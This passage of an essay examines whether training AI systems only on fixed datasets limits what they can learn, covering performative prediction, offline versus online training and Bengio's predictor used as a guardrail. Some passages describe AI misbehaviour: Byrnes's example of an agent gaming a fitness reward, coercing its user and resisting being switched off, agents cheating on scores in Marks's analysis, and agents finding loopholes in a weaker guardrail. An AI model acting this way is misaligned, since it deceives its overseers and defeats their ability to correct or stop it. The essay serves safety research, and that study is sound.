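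In a separate test, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from their observations which feature mattered. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. The explanations supplied information that, by the causal hierarchy theorem, the agents could not have learned from observations alone.

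Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They described the game in words and put four worked examples in the input. Only two of the three features mattered in the examples, and the third mattered in the test. Chinchilla could solve the new game only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. When the examples showed a player who stopped experimenting after finding the right feature, performance fell, and it collapsed when texture was the feature that mattered only in the test.

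These agents trained on an expert's records that were full of interventions, so they did not learn about causes from passive observation alone. The causal systems were also tiny, and Lampinen and colleagues expect training with real interaction to produce more robust strategies. But large text datasets also contain many reports of interventions, and developers who wanted a model that could not experiment would have to remove many of them.

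### Long inputs, saved notes and tools

Learning from results in the input lasts only as long as those results stay there. If one day's heating record takes 50 tokens, 100 days take 5,000, a small part of what leading models can now accept. Some of the language models in Anthropic's 2026 robotics tests improved after practice runs, although those models had also gone through reinforcement learning.

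An agent can make what it learns permanent by saving notes. If it writes "the east valve is connected backwards" in a file and reads the file a month later, it has learned something about the building without any change to its parameters. If twenty controllers share the file, all of them learn it. Tools let a model experiment by running a program or moving a valve and comparing the result with its prediction.

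Bengio and colleagues give their predictor no memory that it can write to between questions, so its answer depends only on the present question. They regard this as an additional protection against strategies that need to persist from one answer to the next. However, the program around the predictor can copy earlier results into the next question, which gives the system as a whole a memory.

### Retraining on the effects of the last model

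Retraining can change a system's behaviour over the years even if each model has no memory and every dataset is fixed. Suppose a power company announces every evening the probability *p* that the grid will fail that night. When the figure is high, people charge batteries and heat their homes early, which strains the grid, so the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The company retrains as follows:

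1. It trains a model on records from before the announcements began, when the grid failed on 10% of nights. The model's forecast is 0.1.
2. The company announces 0.1, people react, and the grid fails on 18% of nights. A new model, trained from scratch on those nights, forecasts 0.18.
3. The company announces 0.18, and the grid fails on 24.4% of nights. The next model forecasts 0.244.

If each dataset is large and contains only the nights since the last retraining, the forecast after *n* retrainings is

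*p*ₙ = 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8ⁿ.

After ten retrainings it is about 0.46, and it keeps approaching 0.5. The grid then fails nearly five times as often as it did before anyone published a forecast.

No model in this series has a goal. Each one fits a dataset that was complete before training began, and no update rewards a model for raising the failure rate. Each run can even satisfy consequence invariance, which allows later datasets to include the effects of earlier answers. The drift therefore differs from the behaviour that Krueger and colleagues produced by selecting among learners, and removing rewards does not prevent the drift.

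The company could detect the feedback early. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* proves that, in models like this one, three successive forecasts are enough to measure it. Dividing the second change in the forecast by the first gives (0.244 − 0.18)/(0.18 − 0.1) = 0.8, the strength of the public's reaction. The company can then calculate both the original 10% and the eventual 50% without waiting for more forecasts. This fails if the reaction changes between rounds, for example because people stop believing the announcements.

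The same paper applies its analysis to language models that learn from a mixture of human text and the previous model's output. If 90% of each new dataset is model output, about 12% (0.9²⁰) of the first model's errors remain after 20 rounds. Correction is much slower if developers keep all the old data and add new text in the same proportions. Halving the remaining error then takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds. Both results assume unlimited data and a source of human text that the models don't influence. The second assumption becomes less realistic as people read and imitate what models write.

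This kind of feedback can be hard to see in medical records. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) discusses predictions of which patients would die even with curative treatment, so that doctors can offer them palliative care instead. If a patient is wrongly predicted to die, they may die for lack of curative treatment, and the prediction will appear correct in the record. The paper also cites a finding that relying too heavily on a model's predictions leads to more false positives when the model later trains on the resulting data.

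### Stable and optimal forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named this problem in machine learning. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. In the paper's first example, a bank charges a customer a higher interest rate because its model predicts a default, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

They distinguish two kinds of model. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that result from its own use, so retraining would leave it unchanged. It is a fixed point of retraining, as the forecast of 0.5 is for the grid. A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible error once people have reacted to it. The two can be far apart. If the company announces *p*, the expected squared error of its forecast is

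0.1 + 0.6*p*(1 − *p*).

The error is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and only 0.1 at *p* = 0 or *p* = 1. Retraining thus leads to an announcement of 0.5, which makes the grid hardest to predict. A company that tried different models and kept the one with the lowest error in use would end up announcing 0 or 1. An announcement of 1 would make the grid fail on 90% of nights. In a survey whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish two ways of reducing error, learning and steering. Retraining on fixed datasets involves only learning, but it can still have bad results.

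Economists showed in the 1950s that a stable forecast exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the announcement. The actual probability of failure can't be below 0 when the company announces 0 or above 1 when it announces 1, so the announced and actual probabilities must be equal at some value from 0 to 1. Retraining does not always find such a forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss function is smooth and curves upward strongly enough (strong convexity), and if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee disappears if any one of these conditions fails. The loss functions of large neural networks generally lack the required curvature.

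### Remedies and their weaknesses

If the company treated its announcements as interventions, as Bengio and colleagues propose, its model would learn the relationship 0.1 + 0.8*p* instead of a single failure rate. The company would see that publishing forecasts causes failures. But after three announcements, the records cover only the announced values 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, and the model has to extrapolate to all others. If the company announces higher figures on cold nights, the weather also confounds the effect of the announcement.

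It is simpler to ask how likely a failure would be if nobody read the answer. The forecast then stays at 10%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who has read the answer knows that premise is false. A household told 10% actually faces a risk of 18%.

The accuracy of a forecast can also depend on how people respond to it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half. Distancing always prevents a large number of cases, and without it there are many. Any forecast that gives just one probability is therefore wrong. A pair of forecasts, many cases without distancing and few with it, is correct whatever the officials decide.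 This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the stated action, which is plausible for one government decision but harder to arrange for a million households that react differently.

If the company wants one number that remains true after publication, it can publish a fixed point, a forecast that is still accurate once people have reacted to it. When there are several, the program around the predictor needs an auditable rule for choosing one, and Bengio and colleagues suggest preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there are none, the program can publish the forecast that comes closest to being a fixed point. Heitzig objects that any such rule chooses between futures. In his example, a founder asks how likely a start-up is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if published, so whoever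 picks one partly decides what happens to the start-up. Making the rule public makes this choice visible but doesn't remove it.

A fixed point can also be harmful when it is the only one. The forecast of 50% is accurate, but publishing it raises the log-odds of a grid failure by about 2.2 compared with publishing nothing. If grid failure were one of the specified harms and the permitted increase were smaller than that, the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose would withhold the forecast, leaving the public without one.

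Heitzig proposes to avoid the choice by publishing a set of probabilities. The set has to remain correct even if readers act on only part of it, and the system reports the smallest set that a fixed procedure produces. For the grid, the result runs from 10%, the failure rate without a forecast, to 50%, the value retraining would have led to. This assumes that the answer must be an interval and that people's reaction to a range always falls within their reactions to its individual values.

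Such answers can be too wide to be useful, since a hospital deciding whether to hire a generator may need to know which end of that range is closer to the truth. They can also be incomplete. In a detailed version of the start-up example, the smallest set covers 10% to about 26%, with scattered values up to 40%, and leaves out the two optimistic outcomes. A variant that includes them runs from 10% to 90%. Heitzig also leaves open how a system should estimate reactions to answers that nobody has published.

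### What else developers would have to restrict

If developers want the gaps in a fixed dataset to limit a system throughout its use, they also have to control its inputs, its actions and the training of its successors.

| Further restriction | Learning it would prevent | Usefulness it would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Short inputs, cleared after every answer | Comparing the results of several attempts | Work on long documents and long tasks |
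| No saved notes | Carrying results from one session to the next | Familiarity with a particular building or customer |
| No tools or direct control of equipment | Running experiments | Most work as an agent, such as repairing software |
| Screening of the input | Filling gaps that developers left on purpose | Answers about the user's own documents and surroundings |
| No training on records made after the first release | Absorbing the effects of earlier models | Up-to-date knowledge |

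Removing an AI system's tools probably does the most to prevent it from learning in use, given how badly Lampinen and colleagues' agents did when they could only watch. But a person can take the place of a tool. A chatbot might suggest that the caretaker open a valve and report the temperature an hour later, and the caretaker's reply would contain the result of an experiment. To prevent this, developers would have to allow only one answer per conversation and stop users from pasting in earlier ones. Screening inputs is also difficult, because models whose training data lacked material on biological threats could still use that material when somebody put it in the input. A filter would have to recognise such material in every form a user might supply.

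A heating controller has to keep adjusting the heating. If developers gave it only the current temperatures, it could not compare its past actions with their results. It would never detect that a pump was wearing out or that one room had become draughty, and it would keep making the same mistake every morning.

A model that excludes later records becomes more outdated every year. The power company's model, for example, would have no data on a power station built after its first forecast. A less strict rule would admit new records but label each one with the forecast that people had seen, as Bengio and colleagues' treatment of forecasts as interventions requires. The model would stay current, and the company could separate the effect of its announcements from other causes of failure. But the model would also learn more precisely how people react to its forecasts, and a planning program could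 use that knowledge to steer them.

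## What the restriction costs in performance

A system that cannot learn after release is limited to what it learned from its fixed dataset. How much this reduces its performance depends on the task and on how developers choose the data and train the system on them.

### The case for learning from experience

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that training only on fixed datasets severely limits performance. They accept that imitating people can make a system competent at many tasks, but doubt that it can take a system much further, because records of what people already know do not contain new theorems, technologies or scientific discoveries. They also expect any fixed method of producing synthetic data to fall behind as the system improves.

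Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another of their examples is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. In a thought experiment, they suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. Moving from the first explanation to the second took experiments, so they expect a system without contact with the world to become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

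These examples are more convincing for mathematics and games than for physical surroundings. A proof checker can judge millions of attempts easily and without error, but attempts on a boiler can't be tested that way. Silver and Sutton say that earlier agents of this kind did not move from simulation to open-ended reality. The thought experiment shows that somebody has to run experiments, though not necessarily the system in training. Still, if people run all the experiments, the system learns only from those that people thought of. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes to the other extreme and trains agents with no human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

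Steven Byrnes, who once proposed the self-unaware predictor, replied to Silver and Sutton in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that agents that learn from experience will be more capable, but thinks nobody knows how to make them safe. Silver and Sutton would base rewards on measurements, such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter. Byrnes points out that the agent could score well by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise and preventing anyone from switching it off. Silver and Sutton would also let the user's feedback adjust the mix of measurements. Byrnes answers that this doesn't help if every available mix rewards something dangerous, and that the agent could coerce the user when they give feedback.

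Developers can usually fix such problems by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can plan around being switched off. Rewarding only short-term results might reduce the danger, but it would remove the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive. If so, developers cannot recover all the lost performance without giving up some safety.

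### One set of preferences, two ways to use it

Measurements of the gap between offline and online training are more mixed. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of training language models to give answers that people prefer. Both started with the same pairs of answers, labelled to show which was better. The offline method trained the language model directly on these pairs. The online method used them to train a separate preference model, then had the language model write new pairs for the preference model to judge. Both methods used the same loss function.

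The researchers compared the two methods at equal distances from the starting model, because training too hard on an imperfect measure of quality eventually makes the answers worse. They measured distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every answer and grows as the probabilities differ more. On all four datasets, the online method generally gave better answers at the same distance and reached a higher peak quality.

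The online model had no extra information about human preferences, since its judge had learned from the same pairs. Tang and colleagues therefore tested other explanations:

- **Coverage.** They saved everything the online model had written during training, shuffled it and trained a model on it offline. This helped little, except on one dataset of chatbot conversations.
- **Quality.** Training offline on answers from the finished online models barely improved on the starting model.
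- **Judgement.** Offline models were better at telling which stored answer was preferred, with an accuracy of 60% to 70% against about 50% or less for online models. They still wrote worse answers.
- **Loss function and size.** The gap remained with a different kind of loss and with larger models.

When the researchers kept the saved answers in their original order, offline training reproduced the online result because the model received the same updates. Heavy shuffling hurt performance, but slight shuffling did not. Data resembling what the model would have written at the start of training also helped. A plausible explanation is that a model learns most from corrections to the mistakes it is currently making, while a fixed dataset contains corrections to another model's mistakes.

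The main experiments used models with 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but they suggest that part of the performance loss comes from the training procedure and not from missing knowledge of the world. Developers could avoid that part by training a model on scores that a judge, itself trained on fixed data, gives to the model's answers. This would violate consequence-invariance, though, because the scores estimate how much people would like each answer.

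### Memorising and generalising

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the rules change after training. "SFT" is supervised fine-tuning, which here means further training on worked examples. In a card game, an 11-billion-parameter model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The prompt stated the new rule each time.

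| Task under the new rule | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown in a picture | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation figures are the percentage of individual steps the model got right. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that the model kept answering in compass directions regardless of the prompt. However, reinforcement learning worked only after worked examples had taught the model to answer in a consistent format.

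Later papers attribute much of this gap to the training examples. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that models keep applying the old rule when every example uses the same instructions. When they varied the instructions and added written reasoning to the examples, training on fixed demonstrations matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning, and that such comparisons are run under widely varying conditions.

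Changing the loss can also help. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply the loss on each token by the probability the model already gives it, so tokens with a very low probability influence training much less. This takes one line of code, and it improved results on difficult tests of mathematics, programming and image understanding. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the fixed data instead.

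Reinforcement learning does not guarantee generalisation either, since neither method generalised reliably in the block-tower study. But Chu and colleagues' models performed better under a new rule after training on only one rule, whereas Lin and colleagues had to vary the instructions themselves. People who prepare a fixed dataset have to guess which variations will matter later.

### Reasoning and programming in 2026

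Comparisons from 2026 also gave conflicting results. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes an attempt to shorten a model's mathematical reasoning without making it less accurate. The model answered each question eight times, and the researchers trained it on the correct answers of up to 3,500 tokens. When the latest version of a 7-billion-parameter model generated new answers at every step, its answers soon became much shorter and stayed accurate. In a second experiment, the researchers collected 50 steps' worth of answers at a time and trained the model on them as a fixed dataset. They did this seven times. The answers became only modestly shorter, and performance fell substantially. This restriction was mild, because the model still supplied new data seven times.

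*PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) argues the opposite, that offline reinforcement learning is a strong way to teach mathematical reasoning. Offline training removes the feedback loops that can make online training unstable. Experiments with training settings also take less compute, because developers don't have to generate new answers for each one. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) adds that much supposedly online training is not strictly online, because the software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The model therefore learns from a slightly different policy. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that slight shuffling did no harm.

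For programming, *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) argues that stored human code can be almost as suitable for training as a model's own attempts. A model that learned to program from human code writes similar code, so corrections to one also apply to the other. By the same reasoning, human code should become less suitable as the model's code becomes less like it.

Tests of offline models may also be a poor guide to how well the same models would perform after online training. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared 19 models on logic games before and after online reinforcement learning. Their ranking changed significantly, so the best model after offline training was not necessarily the best one to train further.

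### Robots that practise inside a world model

In simulated tests, a world model did not close the gap, even though an agent that has one can practise without acting. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, compared agents on 31 tasks, including walking robots, robot arms and simple games, using the version of Dreamer that preceded Dreamer 4. An active agent collected its own data. A passive agent, which received all of those data from the start but could not act during training, did worse on average. So did a third agent that received the data in their original order, as in Ostrovski and colleagues' Atari experiment.

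In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The places on its final route had appeared a median of 650 times in the data, Chen and colleagues report, compared with 54.5 times for the passive agent's route. They explain the failure as a cycle:

1. The policy practises inside the world model and finds actions that the model wrongly rates as good.
2. An active agent tries those actions, and the results correct its world model. A passive agent's errors remain.
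3. When researchers test the passive agent, it heads for places that the data barely cover.
4. The world model is less accurate there, so the next action is worse and tends to lead somewhere even less familiar.

Training on expert records alone made the problem worse, because those records cover only a few ways of doing a task. A firm that has only a good caretaker's logs is therefore at a disadvantage.

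A little interaction was enough for the passive agent to recover the active agent's performance. It collected 2,000 steps of its own for every 20,000 steps of training. Another version collected data only when its world model's error on its own runs was more than 1.35 times the error on stored runs. It did about as well, with self-collected data making up 5.67% of the total on average. That figure excludes the error checks, which also ran the policy in the environment for four episodes every 5,000 steps.

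Collecting better data also helped. Chen and colleagues had a separate agent explore by seeking out whatever its world model could not yet predict. Passive agents trained on the resulting data generally outperformed the agent that collected it. On hard tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run using camera images, pure exploration produced too much irrelevant data, and combining exploration with the task's reward worked better.

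### Designs between the two extremes

People could gather exploratory data of this kind themselves. A caretaker could set the valves at random on some days, or try settings that a careful caretaker would normally avoid, with somebody present to step in. The dataset stays fixed, and a predictor trained on it still gains nothing from influencing the building. The experiments would leave some rooms cold and take up the caretaker's time, and the data would still have gaps wherever nobody thought to experiment. This design also gives the system much of the knowledge it would need for control. It therefore suits developers who use fixed data to remove the reward for influence, but not those who want to keep such knowledge out of the system.

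Training in simulation allows unlimited trial and error without risk to a real building. This worked for AlphaZero because the rules of Go simulate the game perfectly. A simulated building contains errors, and a policy trained to earn rewards in it may learn to exploit them, as Chen and colleagues' passive agents did. Developers also lose consequence-invariance, because the training rewards the policy for the simulated consequences of its actions.

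Offline training followed by a short online phase probably recovers the most performance. How much it recovers depends on which actions the system will still try after offline training, as Tianwei Ni explains in *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience* (2026). Ni discusses a machine with two levers and a dataset in which nobody pulled the second. Suppose the first lever pays out 30% of the time, and several models trained on the data give estimates of the second's payout rate spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those estimates average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.29. A pessimistic learner that subtracts one standard deviation values the second lever at 0.21, which is less than the first lever's 0.30, so it never pulls the second. If the second lever pays out 90% of the time, that learner wins about 30 times in 100 pulls instead of nearly 90.

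Pessimism during the offline phase can waste the online phase. Ni adds that online reinforcement learning on a limited budget mostly strengthens behaviour a model already shows and rarely adds fundamentally new behaviour. Ni instead proposes training the system to remain uncertain about untried actions and resolve the uncertainty later. For fields such as health care and finance, where trying something new can be unacceptable, Ni still recommends pessimism and no online phase.

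### What happens to the safety advantages online

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks analyses an agent that first learns to imitate records of people doing a task, together with their scores. Its developers then ask it for high-scoring behaviour. In the online phase, the agent's own attempts are added to the records, and it learns to imitate the combined set.

An agent that learns offline from a fixed record of human behaviour does nothing dangerous during that phase. It also picks up human concerns that its score leaves out. If no caretaker in the record ever turned off the heat in an occupied room to save fuel, the agent is unlikely to do so, even if its score measures only fuel use. It is also unlikely to invent new behaviour, such as cheating on the score or resisting being switched off.

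These advantages may fade in online training. Once the agent finds a way to cheat, cheating becomes part of what it imitates. Marks hopes this would happen slowly, because the model treats a new behaviour as unusual until it is common in the records. People would then have time to notice it and give negative feedback. Marks also suggests always drawing a fixed share of the data, such as half, from the original human records.

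That safeguard is weaker if developers also ask for exceptional scores. Suppose 500 of 1,000 records are human and the agent cheated in 50 of its own. Those 50 have the highest scores. Cheating makes up only 5% of the data, but if developers ask for behaviour typical of the top 5% of scores, every matching record is a case of cheating. They could instead ask for a fixed score that people often reach. Human records would continue to match it, but the agent would then have little reason to do better than people.

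Marks is not confident in all of this reasoning and proposes experiments to test it, such as training agents on well-behaved demonstrations in small simulated worlds, then measuring how long bad behaviour takes to appear during online training and whether it appears suddenly. The results matter for the whole design because human feedback helps only if people have time to give it.

### Whether developers would adopt a weaker system

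Even a modest loss of performance could stop companies from using the restriction. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Yoshua Bengio describes the problem as a race. A company that holds back a dangerous model falls behind its competitors and becomes irrelevant, so taking the risk is rational for each company but bad for everyone. Countries face the same pressure.

Bengio does not expect his predictor's cost to be "really significantly different" from that of current models, because it would use the same raw data, networks and training techniques, with a different objective and a different presentation of the data. He expects it to be more capable, because it would have to reason in explicit steps and learn what causes what. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted this because companies would presumably be investing in the approach if it were true. Bengio replied that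 he had not yet published the mathematics and that companies are too busy competing to give much attention to a new method. At the time, LawZero was still planning experiments to test his claim on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and on larger, fine-tuned models.

The claim is most plausible for a pure predictor, since Ostrovski and colleagues' copied agent lost its skill at playing but not at predicting. But companies want agents, and Bengio would train one on records of what other agents did and what followed, which brings back the problem of coverage. He suggests that the system could also propose informative experiments, with a guardrail to reject harmful ones. This might close the gap, but the system would then no longer be learning only from a fixed dataset.

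Companies could also keep their existing agents and use the predictor only as a guardrail that blocks actions too likely to cause harm. The fixed dataset would then restrict only the guardrail, and an agent would lose performance only when the guardrail blocked an action. Wiblin estimated that adding the guardrail would roughly double the computing cost, and Bengio agreed. He added that a guardrail might need less computing power than an agent because it specialises in predicting harm, but warned that an agent could find loopholes in a less capable guardrail.

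Rules that bind every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage, but users would still get a weaker product. Bengio thinks governments would regulate more readily if there were a demonstrably safe way to build capable systems. He proposes a treaty whose members would develop advanced AI safely, refrain from using it to dominate others, and share its benefits. Inspectors would have to check more than the dataset, because a company could keep the dataset fixed and still choose among finished models by their effects.

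Critics also doubt that the design will be ready in time. In Wiblin's version of their case, if current practice carries a 50% risk of disaster and patching the worst faults would reduce it to 10%, the patches would remove 40 percentage points of risk and a perfect design would remove only the remaining 10. This calculation depends on how well patching works. If patching reduced the risk only to 40%, the perfect design would remove four times as much risk as the patches.

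Bengio replies that people should pursue both, and that his approach will not take a decade. An early, rough version could serve as a guardrail while a better one is developed. But the full mathematical guarantees require training from scratch, and a competitive agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which LawZero cannot afford. Whether it arrives in time therefore depends partly on the competing companies or on governments.

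### Accidents from ignorance

Lower performance can itself be dangerous. If a heating controller is trained on logs that contain no pump failures, it may respond to one by opening valves to no effect while the pipes on the top floor freeze. Silver and Sutton argue that learning from experience could improve safety in such cases. A fixed system may not detect that equipment has broken or that a pandemic has changed how people behave, but an agent that keeps learning could adapt. It could also detect that it is upsetting people and adjust. They concede that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems less dependent on human data may be harder to interpret.

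Online learning causes accidents too, because the agent has to make mistakes to learn, but developers can confine many of those accidents to a few supervised sites. Suppose a controller learning online leaves one building cold on three nights, and the firm then copies it to 1,000 buildings. A controller trained on logs would avoid those three cold nights. But if the logs lack a kind of weather that comes once a year, and the controller handles it badly, all 1,000 buildings go cold every year.

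A system that recognises unfamiliar situations could hand over to a person. Chen and colleagues' comparison of errors on new and stored runs could help detect such situations, and Bengio wants his predictor to report its confidence in each answer so that the guardrail can reject unreliable ones. Handing over would prevent some accidents by interrupting the system's work, but the person would have to take over in the unusual conditions where the system's help would be most useful.

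An alarm for unfamiliar situations does not catch confident mistakes. The controller that learned from logs without a weather column would close the valve on a freezing night, and the alarm would not go off because nothing in the controller's data would look unusual.
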